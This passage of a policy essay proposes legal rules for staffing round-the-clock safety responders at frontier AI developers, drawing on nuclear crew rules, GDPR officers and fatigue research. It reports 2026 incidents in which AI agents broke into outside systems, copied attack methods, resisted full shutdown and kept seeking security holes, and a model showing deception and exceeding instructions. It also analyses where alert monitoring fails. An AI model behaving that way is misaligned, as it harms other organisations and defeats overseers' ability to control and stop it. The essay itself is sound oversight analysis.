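OpenAI made its appeal in an essay by its chief global affairs officer, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). The essay called for mandatory national rules that depend on how capable a model is. Developers would have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, show that effective safeguards were in place, and promptly notify any organisation whose systems a model had broken into. The essay did not mention staffing. However, a regulator could use the duty to show effective safeguards to ask for evidence that somebody answers alerts, since an alert offers little protection if nobody responds to it.

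The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is less demanding. President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a signatory that left its alerts unread every weekend would face no penalty under it.

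The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026), a proposed ballot initiative numbered 25-0034A1, goes much further than either but would not require developers to keep safety staff on duty. The amended text, which its proponent submitted in January, would create a state commission and oblige frontier companies to maintain effective human control in proportion to a system's capability and autonomy. Under its interim rules, a company would have to notify the commission before letting a system operate for more than 24 hours without a person checking in or giving approval. A company could stay below that limit with one check a day, but the agents in the July breach needed only about half a day.

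The initiative could still spread night cover indirectly. The commission would publish a list of "demonstrated best practices", measures that at least one frontier company had used successfully and that others of similar size could adopt. It would certify the companies that met them. A company without a certificate could face a delay of up to 180 days in expanding its models' capabilities if the commission found that its protections were materially inadequate, that this created a risk of harm, and that a certified competitor had shown that better protections were feasible. If the commission put OpenAI's 24-hour paging on the list, OpenAI's rivals would have a strong reason to copy it, and OpenAI would have a more direct reason to keep it than any current law provides.

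Such a system could never require more than the best company already does. Oldham made this limit explicit by forbidding the commission to delay the whole industry at once. The commission might have had no example of night cover for model behaviour to list before August 2026, when OpenAI announced its new paging rules.

### Why legislators chose disclosure

American law has no staffing rules, and lawmakers in California and New York chose weaker requirements after considering stricter bills. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's earlier frontier AI bill, and commissioned an expert report that became the basis for SB 53. According to ZwillGen, a law firm, SB 53 left out SB 1047's requirements for safety procedures before training, yearly audits, 72-hour reporting and the ability to shut a model down completely. In New York, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law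 After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes how lawmakers replaced much of the original bill's text with California's. The original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence, IAPP reports, while the final law allows up to $1 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

There is a serious argument for this restraint. Ziosi and her co-authors describe a dilemma in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed to severe harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by leaving safety practices to the companies, which have most of the expertise, and having them disclose evidence that the state can check and later laws can use. A supporter of this approach could fairly say that a night rota is the kind of detail a legislature would get wrong.

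The 2026 incidents weaken this argument because they supplied much of the missing evidence. Ziosi and her co-authors themselves write that once-hypothetical risks have now been documented, and mention models that gained unauthorised access to outside databases. OpenAI also struggled in July to shut down every version of the models responsible, and a full shutdown capability is one of the requirements legislators dropped after SB 1047.

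This evidence came mainly from Hugging Face and from reports that OpenAI chose to publish or commission, not from the disclosure law. Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymized annual summary is not due until January 2027. A supporter of mandates can reasonably object to waiting for a system from which the public has so far learned so little about night cover.

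The same evidence gives weaker support for prescribing staff numbers, because absent staff were a plausible cause of only one of OpenAI's delays. If the incidents justify requiring more than disclosure, they support a rule about who must stop the work, and when, more strongly than a rule about how many staff must be on duty.

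## Defining the posts and their power to stop work

A law that requires someone to stop a dangerous run must describe that person precisely enough for an inspector to identify them. OpenAI's public documents would not help the inspector much. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's framework duty. The part on responsibility for risk names two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC and OpenAI Ireland Limited, and the Irish company's board. Unnamed "response teams" investigate and contain incidents.

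The framework also lists round-the-clock incident response (misprinted as "27/7/365") among its security controls. OpenAI has therefore promised some form of night cover in a document that California can enforce. But the promise appears among measures to protect models from theft and intrusion, and an inspector could not tell from it who was on duty or whether that person could stop a training run.

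One way to test a definition is to ask who had to act at a particular moment, such as 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco on July 19, 2026, when the alert that exposed OpenAI's agents arrived. A good definition identifies one person, but OpenAI's August rule would make three teams responsible, and each could assume another was handling the alert.

### Three posts

A regulator could start with the three posts below. The times are illustrative.

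| | Duty responder | Senior specialist | Accountable executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Reads every urgent alert, halts the work or records why it may continue, and hands over open cases in writing | Helps the responder interpret strange behaviour, at any hour | Signs the staffing plan, funds it and answers to the regulator for it |
| Reports to | The head of safety operations | A manager in research or safety, but never the leader of the run in question | The chief executive, with direct access to the board |
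| Deputy | A second responder, whom the system pages after five minutes' silence | A specialist from another team | A named executive with full powers when the first is out of reach |
| Limits | Cannot restart a halted run or downgrade an alert | Cannot extend the responder's time limit or overrule a halt | Cannot order a responder to let a run continue |

The written handover is there so that a warning like the May sighting of the message board reaches whoever decides on a restart.

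The senior specialist post exists because a company probably cannot put a leading researcher on every night shift. The responder may wait for the specialist to call back while the run continues, so contacting the specialist must not pause the time limit. If the specialist does not answer, the responder decides alone.

Anthropic has had something close to an accountable executive. As of 2025, according to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, a report on a model's dangerous capabilities needed sign-off from the chief executive, the board and a Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer's approval concerned whether a model had adequate safeguards. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. A staffing law would give the executive more routine duties, including finding the money to staff Sunday shifts. It should also bar anyone whose bonus depends on a release date from holding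 the job.

### Halting and restarting a run

Developers save the state of a training run at intervals, so a needless pause mainly wastes the hours the computers stand idle. If a two-hour pause cost $200,000 and letting a real breach continue cost $20 million, pausing would be worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert was real exceeded 1 per cent ($200,000 divided by $20 million).

The person on duty may weigh the decision differently from the company. If a mistaken halt would damage her career but a mistaken decision to continue would seem reasonable, she may wait until she is nearly certain that a halt is needed. The company may also leave harm to outsiders out of its own assessment.

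These costs are a reason to give many people the power to halt work. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the company's 2023 rules, proposed that four separate groups should each have a "big red button" for emergencies. It gave the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers could advise against the 1986 launch but could not stop it.

The duty responder should also be obliged to halt work, because someone who merely has the power to do so can talk himself out of using it. The obligation should apply whenever a model has gone outside its permitted limits, even if the responder can trace the behaviour to a known test, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on June 27. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would go further and count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. That would catch more near misses, but a model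 in training may try forbidden things so often that the run would make little progress. The rule could instead require a person to review a blocked attempt and halt work if an attempt succeeds.

Fewer people should be able to restart a run. OpenAI's monitor for models on long tasks can pause a session and alert the user, who may then choose to continue. This is sensible when a coding assistant has gone off task, but after a breach it would leave the decision with the person who most wants the run finished. OpenAI's restart after July 5 also showed that fixing the security holes is not enough if the agents keep looking for new ones.

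Restarting a run after a real breach should require a written explanation of the model's behaviour and approval from both the accountable executive and a specialist who does not work on that run. After a false alarm, the specialist's approval should be enough, and it should come within about an hour. If every restart took a week, responders would soon become reluctant to halt runs.

Someone who halts a costly run by mistake needs protection too. California protects employees who report certain dangers, but halting a run is different from reporting a danger. A staffing law could forbid developers to dismiss, demote or underpay anyone for halting a run in good faith on the evidence available at the time. Colleagues should still review each halt, because false alarms show where the monitors need work, but the review should stay out of the responder's personnel file. Someone who repeatedly halts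 runs for no good reason may need retraining or another job, and the developer should have to show the pattern before moving them.

### OpenAI's proposals of September 2026

On September 28, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind other dangerous industries use, though OpenAI called that an aspiration. The Indian Express noted that the guidelines don't cover a model's internal or external deployment.

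According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese account of the guidelines, a colleague would look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent, and the training team would have to reply. The research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. The senior leaders in charge of the run would answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would reflect this. If nobody acknowledged a priority alert within a set time, the affected run would pause automatically. IT之家 reported that OpenAI had begun putting the recommendations into practice.

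A veto would let the head of safety block a run even if everyone else wanted it. This would be a change from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, under which an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations.

But two of the three veto holders have research jobs, and the third, the head of safety, may report to a research executive. According to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, OpenAI in July put safety and research under one vice president, Mia Glaese, who reported to the chief research officer. If that reporting line still stands, the head of safety would be vetoing her own managers' projects. The newsletter writer thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, to avoid concentrating veto power at one level of management.

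In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) doubts that such reviews can work yet. He argues that nobody knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so reviewers will fall back on unprincipled judgment while under heavy pressure to let work continue. A veto holder in that position can always find a reason to let it continue. His objection applies less to a duty responder, who has to decide only whether a model has just done something forbidden, not whether it is safe.

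A performance review that cuts a leader's bonus over an incident gives the leader a reason to prevent incidents, but also a reason to argue that an awkward event was not one. Having somebody else grade the events would help.

The automatic pause is the most useful proposal at night, but it takes effect only if no one acknowledges the alert. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that a reviewer acknowledged the alert on September 20, so the proposed pause would not have stopped that run. The timer should stop only when the responder halts the work or records a reason for letting it continue.

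If OpenAI's Control Room fails, model output stops by default, according to Mint's *How OpenAI’s New Control Room Will Monitor AI Safety Risk*. A staffing law could apply the same default when a responder doesn't answer.

### The shift technical advisor

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he left, argued in October that AI laboratories need the kind of redundancy nuclear plants use to guard against human error. He also thought new rules alone would not be enough, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. The nuclear industry's experience supports both points.

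Early on March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators wrongly concluded that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. The leak continued for more than two hours, until a supervisor who had just arrived saw what was wrong and had a backup valve closed.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then required plants to have a shift technical advisor with a degree in engineering or science, or the equivalent, and training in how the plant behaves during accidents. Advisors had to be able to reach the control room within ten minutes at any hour. They advised the shift supervisor but did not work the controls or command the operators, and so were free to think about what the plant was doing. Between emergencies, they reviewed operating experience, including mistakes at other plants.

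The rule gave every control room access to engineering knowledge fairly quickly, because an engineer could become an advisor without first getting an operator's license. No one knows how many accidents it prevented.

The rule's wording also let a plant meet the ten-minute limit with an engineer asleep in another building. A crew that had run the reactor for years had little reason to defer to a graduate who had never run it. The NRC had intended the post as a stopgap until supervisors were better trained. In 1985 it let plants combine the post with a senior operator's job on the same shift, and encouraged them to work towards having the shift supervisor do both. A plant that did this got a supervisor with an engineering education but lost the second person. In an emergency, the supervisor would be busiest when he also needed to stand back and question his own decisions.

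The advisor could manage without stop authority because the operator at the controls had it. An AI developer that copied only the advisor's post would have an expert but nobody for that expert to advise. The advisor's post is a better model for the senior specialist than for the duty responder, and the 1985 merger is a good reason to forbid one person from holding both of those posts on the same shift.

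### The data protection officer

Since 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required public bodies, and companies whose main business involves monitoring people or using sensitive data on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer. The officer advises the organisation, checks that it complies and deals with the regulator. A staffing law could borrow the GDPR's definition of the job (Articles 37 to 39) almost unchanged.

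The employer must involve the officer in good time and supply the necessary resources. It may not tell the officer how to do the work, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and may hold another position only if the two do not conflict. The employer must give the regulator the officer's contact details.

Belgium's regulator enforced these rules in 2020, when it fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its data protection officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit, and so was checking his own departments. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the chip maker X-FAB, that an officer may not hold a second job that involves deciding why and how the organisation uses personal data. The equivalent conflict at a frontier developer would be a responder who also decides what a training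 run is for.

A data protection officer without enough time or access holds the post in name only. In January 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, reported on a survey with more than 17,000 replies. It found that some officers had too few resources, conflicting duties and no regular way of reporting to top management. Even a well-supported officer can only advise. If the company hears the advice and carries on anyway, the officer can record the disagreement or call the regulator. That may be enough for a dispute about customer records, but it would be far too slow if a model were breaking into another company's servers.

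Protection from dismissal also has a weak point, because an employer that wants to remove its officer can reorganise the department and say that the dismissal had nothing to do with the officer's work. The German company Leistritz dismissed its officer in 2018, citing a restructuring that would outsource data protection. German law allows an employer to dismiss a mandatory officer only for serious cause. In 2022 the Court of Justice confirmed that member states may set stricter rules than the GDPR in this way, provided that they do not undermine the regulation's aims.

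### Independence and knowledge

The nuclear advisor grew close to the people he was meant to check, and many data protection officers are still too removed from the work to know what is going on. A duty responder could fail in either way. Someone outside the research team is freer to stop its work because they have no stake in the result and no friends on the project, but they may not understand what the model is doing.

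Outside assessors may get to see little of a developer's work, as OpenAI's new programme shows. In November the company announced that staff from four organisations would become "embedded assessors". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects the arrangement to deepen. An assessor with so little access would probably not have heard about the message board that an OpenAI team noticed in May.

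Insiders do sometimes stop a project. In September, after the merger of safety and research, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed more deception and a tendency to exceed its instructions. But the company had time to consider that decision, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it part of the normal course of business. An overnight responder has half an hour to decide and may be stopping a run that the head of research cares about.

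The responder probably only needs to be independent of the particular run. A researcher who spends three months on the safety rota knows how models behave. If a manager outside research sets her pay and no one on the rota covers their own team's runs, she can halt a run without much fear. But she may hesitate to annoy a future boss, so her protection from penalties has to continue after she returns to research. At a small developer where everyone works on the same model, the responder may have to come from outside the company.

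### The Preparedness team

Definitions tied to a particular team can quickly go out of date. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI appointed Dylan Scandinaro to lead the team in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. In August the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams.

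OpenAI disputes this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. In both accounts, separate people are responsible for separate risks. The dispute is largely about whether that arrangement is still a team.

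Suppose a law had required "the Preparedness team" to keep a responder on duty. In August the regulator would have had to decide whether the team existed. OpenAI could have shown that it did with an organisation chart, and nobody would have checked who was answering alerts. The Next Web reports that OpenAI had dissolved two earlier safety groups, for superalignment and AGI readiness, so a law that named a team might have needed rewriting each time.

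Naming a post is safer than naming a team, but a title can also remain in a document after the job is gone. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists a Head of Preparedness among those who may propose changes to it. By August, according to The Next Web, Scandinaro had moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. A title may also carry no power. In Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a former senior employee said that Aleksander Mądry, the Preparedness team's first leader, was at one point the only person at OpenAI in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

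Reorganisation can be good for safety, and the law should not forbid it. The Next Web points out that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on, and that experts who sit with the engineers may do better. After a reorganisation, a regulator needs to know who has taken over each duty, from what date and with what powers.

### A model definition

A law could put these requirements into seven clauses, each aimed at a particular way of complying on paper.

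| Clause | Loophole it closes |
|---|---|
| At every hour, one named duty responder covers each frontier training run, test and deployment in which a model can use tools. | Paging several teams so that nobody in particular has to act, or covering training but not deployment |
| The responder can stop the work alone, using a method that the developer has tested. | Hiring a night clerk who must phone for permission |
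| The responder must stop the work if a model has gone outside its permitted limits, even during a test of dangerous behaviour. | Explaining away a true alarm |
| The work stops automatically 30 minutes after an urgent alert unless the responder has recorded a reason to continue. If the automatic stop fails, the responder stops the work by hand. | Acknowledging an alert and then doing nothing |
| After a real breach, work restarts only when the accountable executive and a specialist from outside the run have approved a written explanation of the model's behaviour. | Patching the known holes and carrying on |
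| Nobody holds two of the three posts at once, or takes orders about an alert from the leader of the run. | Merging the checker with the person being checked |
| The developer may not penalise a halt made in good faith. It may reorganise a post only after naming a successor and telling the regulator. | Punishing the responder, or abolishing the job in a restructuring |

A developer could still avoid most of this by classing fewer alerts as urgent. The regulator should therefore approve the list of urgent events, which ought to include at least unauthorised internet access, the use of stolen credentials and tampering with logs. A developer would have to apply to the regulator before removing an event from the list.

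## Setting the number of people on duty

Keeping one responder on duty at all hours takes about six employees, so any staffing requirement would cost a developer more than the number of posts suggests. Whether one responder is enough depends mostly on how many alerts arrive and how many are false. A law could fix a minimum crew, set a maximum response time, or require each developer to write a staffing plan for the regulator to approve.

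### From posts to employees

A year has 8,760 hours, and an employee on a 40-hour week is paid for 2,080 of them. If we assume, for illustration, 25 days of leave, 10 public holidays, 8 days of sickness and 17 days of training, the employee is available for 1,600 hours. Staffing one post around the clock therefore takes 8,760 ÷ 1,600, or about 5.5 full-time equivalents (FTE, the work of one full-time employee over a year).

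Handovers slightly increase the hours needed. If the outgoing and incoming responders overlap for half an hour at each of three daily shift changes, covering the post takes about 9,300 hours a year, or 5.8 FTE. A team of six then has fewer than 300 spare hours a year. If one member resigns, the other five must each work about five extra hours a week until a replacement qualifies.

On-call duty takes far less labour, but it doesn't reduce the number of people needed. *Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book by Google engineers about keeping the company's services running, recommends that nobody spend more than a quarter of their time on call. If a first responder and a backup are always on call, the team needs at least eight people, each on call one week in four. They do their ordinary jobs during the day. If calls and lost sleep take up ten of the team's working hours a week, the total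 is 520 hours a year, or about a third of an FTE.

A post staffed around the clock takes six people away from other work, while an on-call rota takes a little time from each of eight people. The rota suits a developer with plenty of researchers who can judge a model's behaviour, but it would exhaust them if there were only five.

Another option is to spread the post over three offices, so that everyone works in daylight. In winter, nine-to-five shifts in San Francisco, London and Singapore cover all 24 hours without overlapping. In summer, the clocks go forward in San Francisco and London but not in Singapore, so nobody is at work for an hour after San Francisco closes. Each office also has to cover its shift on Saturdays and Sundays. Two people per office could just about supply the hours, but whenever one was away, the other would have to work seven days a week. A more realistic minimum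 is three per office, or nine in total.

| Arrangement | Labour | Fewest qualified people | Night work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffed post in one office | 5.8 FTE | 6 | One person every night |
| Staffed post across three offices | 5.8 FTE | 9 | None |
| On-call rota with a backup | About 0.3 FTE, plus on-call pay | 8 | Only when an alert wakes someone |

A company could also share a post among so many people that none of them gets any practice. US nuclear rules prevent this by requiring a reactor operator to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep a licence active, according to the copy of the federal code on CustomsMobile. One post has about 182 twelve-hour shifts in a quarter, so at most 36 people could share it. An AI developer that put every researcher on the rota for one night a year would fall well short of that standard.

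### From alerts to posts

The figures in this example are invented. A developer runs a million agent sessions a day, and its monitoring software wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them. A person needs 15 minutes to dismiss each false alarm. Dismissing all 1,000 takes 250 hours a day, or 91,250 hours a year, which is the work of about 57 full-time staff.

| False-alarm rate | Review time per day | Staff needed | Staff needed if software first dismisses 90% of false alarms |
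|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,500 hours | 570 FTE | 57 FTE |
| 0.1% | 250 hours | 57 FTE | 5.7 FTE |
| 0.01% | 25 hours | 5.7 FTE | 0.6 FTE |
| 0.001% | 2.5 hours | 0.6 FTE | 0.06 FTE |

The number of staff needed is proportional to the false-alarm rate. Halving the rate from 0.1 per cent to 0.05 per cent would reduce the staff needed by about 28 people, a bigger difference than any plausible staffing rule could make.

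Automated sorting software that dismisses false alarms will also dismiss some real alerts, which the table does not account for. Suppose that one alert a day is real, and the software discards 90 per cent of the false alarms and 2 per cent of the real alerts. The developer needs 51 fewer people, but about seven real alerts a year go unread. If it sets the software to discard 99 per cent of the false alarms and 10 per cent of the real alerts, it needs less than one person, but about 36 real alerts a year go unread. A regulator who looked only at how quickly staff cleared their queue would prefer the second setting. The developer should therefore have to measure how many real alerts its software discards, which it can do by feeding in known cases.

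Most alerts can also wait until morning. If 5 per cent of the 1,000 are urgent, the duty responder has 50 a day to read, or 12.5 hours of work spread over 24. One staffed post can manage that, and daytime staff can deal with the rest.

It may look wasteful to have a responder who is idle for half the night, but the idle time is what keeps the queue short. If alerts arrive at random and each takes 15 minutes, queueing theory gives the average wait before anyone opens one:

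average wait = 15 minutes × *u* ÷ (2 × (1 − *u*))

Here *u* is the share of time the responder is busy. With 50 urgent alerts a day, *u* is 0.52 and the average wait is about 8 minutes. With 77 alerts, *u* is 0.8 and the average wait is 30 minutes, so the average alert would reach OpenAI's 30-minute limit before anyone opened it. When *u* is 0.9, the average wait is more than an hour.

Real alerts are likely to wait longer than this, because they arrive in bursts rather than at random. When hundreds of agents copied one another's method of attack in July, a monitor watching them might have raised hundreds of alerts within an hour. A developer therefore needs a second responder on call, even if the first is idle most nights.

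### Fatigue and attention

These calculations assume that a responder works as well in the eighth hour of a night shift as in the first. Industries with longer experience of night work do not make this assumption, and they limit working hours.

Part 26 of the NRC's regulations limits working hours for US nuclear workers whose duties directly affect safety and security. An operator may work no more than 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days, and must normally have ten hours off between shifts. Someone could stay within those limits and still grow more tired every week, so the rules also require regular days off. The NRC's *Alternative to Minimum Days Off Requirements* (2011) proposed a second way to control this cumulative fatigue, and plants can now instead limit average hours to 54 a week over periods of up to six weeks.

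Such limits are a backstop and a poor basis for planning a rota. An employee who worked 54 hours a week for 46 weeks a year would supply 2,484 hours, so a developer could staff a post around the clock with three and a half people instead of five and a half. A law that fixed the number of posts without limiting hours would encourage developers to cut staff this way.

In June 2026 the NRC proposed replacing many of its prescriptive fitness-for-duty rules with performance-based ones. The proposal would keep minimum protection against fatigue, according to the law firm Pillsbury, but a plant could use other controls for up to 60 days if outside conditions forced staff to stay on site. An AI law would need a similar exception because the same few specialists may be needed for weeks after a serious breach, and sending them home could slow the response. That exception should also have a time limit.

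EU law could make a fast on-call rota much more expensive. The Working Time Directive limits the average working week to 48 hours, including overtime, though some member states let individual workers opt out. Time on call at home usually does not count as work. But in 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that standby time at home was working time for Rudy Matzak, a Belgian volunteer firefighter who had to stay within eight minutes of his station. In a 2021 case about a Slovenian television technician, the court explained that all standby time counts if the constraints very significantly limit what the worker can do with it. A short response deadline and frequent calls both make this more likely.

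Suppose a developer in Dublin must have someone at a laptop within five minutes, and a court decides that being on call this way is working time. A week has 128 hours outside office hours. Split among eight people, these add 16 hours to each person's average week, bringing it to 56 hours, which is over the limit. The developer would need 16 people on the rota or would have to cut the daytime hours of the original eight. A legislator who shortens a response time from 30 minutes to five may therefore double the team without intending to. However, a responder who can work from anywhere with a laptop is freer than a firefighter, so a court might decide that the time is not working time.

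Google limits the number of incidents as well as the hours. Its engineers found that an incident takes about six hours on average, including the investigation and written review, so they recommend no more than two in a 12-hour shift. Most false alarms would take far less time, but each one can still wake somebody. If an on-call team can handle at most four urgent alerts a day, the developer in the example can have no more than one false urgent alert per 250,000 sessions, and it needs a staffed post if there are 50 a day.

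People also think poorly just after waking, an effect sleep researchers call sleep inertia. A 2000 review by Patricia Tassi and Alain Muzet found that it seldom lasts more than 30 minutes unless the person was already short of sleep. OpenAI gives its responders the same amount of time, 30 minutes, to rule out a false alarm.

A responder who stays awake, by contrast, has trouble paying attention when almost nothing happens. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a clock face in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half-hour. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for a tool. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Mathias Fleck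 and Stephen Mitroff then found that many of these misses were hasty key presses, which disappeared when people could correct their last answer. But Wolfe's group later found a similar effect among newly trained airport screeners.

In the alert example, about one flagged session in a thousand is a real incident, which is ten times rarer than the rarest targets in Wolfe's experiment. His percentages do not apply here, because reading a transcript for 15 minutes is different from glancing at a picture. Still, someone who has dismissed 999 alerts in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be false too. Airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray stream to make targets more common and to find out which screeners miss them. A developer could plant simulated incidents among its alerts for the same reasons. It could also give night staff other useful work and limit how long they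 read alerts without a break.

### A fixed minimum crew

The US nuclear crew table is the best-known rule of this kind. The NRC published it in July 1983, four years after the accident at Three Mile Island, to set a minimum number of licensed operators for every shift. A plant with one operating reactor needs two senior operators and two operators on each shift. At 5.5 full-time employees per post, filling those four posts around the clock takes 22 employees.

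The NRC bases the number of operators on duty at a nuclear reactor on what the crew has to do. Under its *Conditions of licenses* (10 CFR 50.54), a senior operator must be in the control room whenever a reactor is operating, and another licensed person must be at its controls. The NRC explained in a 1980 letter that a second senior operator is needed because the shift supervisor has to walk around the plant. The rule also prevents some double counting, since a senior operator who is supervising the movement of fuel must have no other duties at the time.

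Requiring a fixed crew ensures that people who have passed an examination are on duty. It is also easy to check, because an inspector needs only the rota, the list of licences and a look round the control room. But an operator can comply in full and still be unsafe. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found serious safety problems persisted in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima accident, despite formal compliance.

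It is also unclear what unit a staffing rule for AI should use. Reactors are distinct objects, so a regulator can set the number of people needed for each one. If a law required one responder per AI developer, a company with a million agent sessions a day would need no more responders than one with a thousand. If it required one per training run, a company could describe several runs as one. The number of urgent alerts is the most relevant measure, but the company's own software determines that number. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and argues that finding out why a nuclear policy would not transfer to AI is a useful lesson. For staffing, the lesson is that a fixed number can serve as a minimum but can't be used to work out how many people a large developer needs.

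### A required response time

A law could leave the number of staff to the developer and require only that somebody respond to alerts in time. The developer could then use a night shift, an on-call rota or offices in three time zones. The number of people needed would depend on how many alerts the company's monitor raises, so a company with too many alerts would have to add staff or improve the monitor.

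The law's time limit should apply to the decision to halt or continue. The ten-minute limit for nuclear shift technical advisors covered only their arrival. A law that limited only the time taken to acknowledge an alert would likewise not cover delays such as OpenAI's on September 20.

A company can also meet a target by changing what it records. England once expected ambulances to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 2006 Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described ambulance services whose records showed a suspicious number of arrivals just inside the limit. A developer might similarly reclassify difficult alerts as less urgent, or have responders enter a stock reason for continuing every time.

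Checking that someone responds to alerts takes slightly more work than reading a rota. The paging system records when it sent an alert and when somebody acted, and an inspector can trigger a test alert at three on a Sunday morning. The test shows whether someone answers, but it shows less reliably whether that person would have understood a real incident.

### A staffing plan that the regulator approves

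The third approach lets a company propose its own crew and prove that the crew is large enough. The best example is NuScale Power, an American company that designs small reactors. Its plant would run up to 12 reactors, which it calls modules, from one control room. The crew table covered at most two reactors per control room, and the rule that someone must be at the controls of each reactor could have required up to 12 operators.

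NuScale first proposed six licensed operators, and later three. The NRC judged the smaller crew by a method from *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* (Persensky, Szabo and colleagues, 2005). According to the NRC's evaluation, which NuScale (2021) published with the staffing plan, two crews of three worked through three emergencies in a control room simulator. The first simulated damage to a reactor core. In the second, the crew had to handle a severe accident in one module and other events in another. The third affected every module at once, and the crew had to shut them down by hand.

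The testers measured whether the crews finished their tasks in time, how heavy their workload was and whether they understood what the plant was doing. The crews completed every required task except one administrative job with no deadline, which they set aside to deal with a fault on one of the modules. To check that the test was fair, the NRC watched recordings of every trial and confirmed that NuScale had chosen the participants for their availability, not for their earlier scores. It found that only 3 of the 20 events in the test had come up in training. The NRC also asked what would happen if trouble began while the third operator was elsewhere on site, which the plan allowed. NuScale replied that the two people in the control room could start responding at once and that nothing in the design required them to hurry.

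The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *NuScale Topical Report* (2021), a letter from the NRC's independent expert advisers, supported the crew of three and the removal of the separate engineering advisor. The committee called this a major departure that could set a strong precedent. It wanted an independent engineer present while the first plant started up, and it warned that operators might trust their computer displays too much. It recommended drills for partial, confusing display failures as well as complete ones.

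The approval applies only if the plant's safety analysis does not rely on operators to control the accidents that the plant is designed to withstand. Even rarer accidents must require only a few important human actions, which a single operator can easily recognise and complete from the control room. The simulator had modelled 50-megawatt modules, but NuScale was already planning 60-megawatt ones. If the larger modules give operators more to do, the company cannot rely on the old test.

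A developer could copy this method fairly closely. It could test a proposed night crew by replaying a mix of past incidents, invented ones and ordinary false alarms, then measure how many incidents the crew caught and how quickly. The approval could then carry conditions. For example, one responder might be enough as long as urgent alerts stayed below 50 a day and the automatic stop passed a monthly test. If either condition was not met, the developer would have to add staff or test the crew again.

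This approach is slow, though. The NRC took 11 months, from June 2020 to May 2021, to evaluate NuScale's plan for three operators, after already spending years on the crew of six. If a regulator took that long with a company changing as quickly as OpenAI did in 2026, the plan would be out of date by the time it was approved. Approving conditions instead of procedures would help, because the developer could change its software freely as long as the conditions still held.

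A company can also make the test easier to pass by choosing easy scenarios or putting its best people on shift. A regulator needs experts to notice this. Even the NRC is losing some of its most experienced staff, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

The NRC has nevertheless moved further towards plans. Its new licensing rules for reactors, known as Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The rules are optional, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes them as less prescriptive than the two older routes to a licence, which remain available and still use the crew table.

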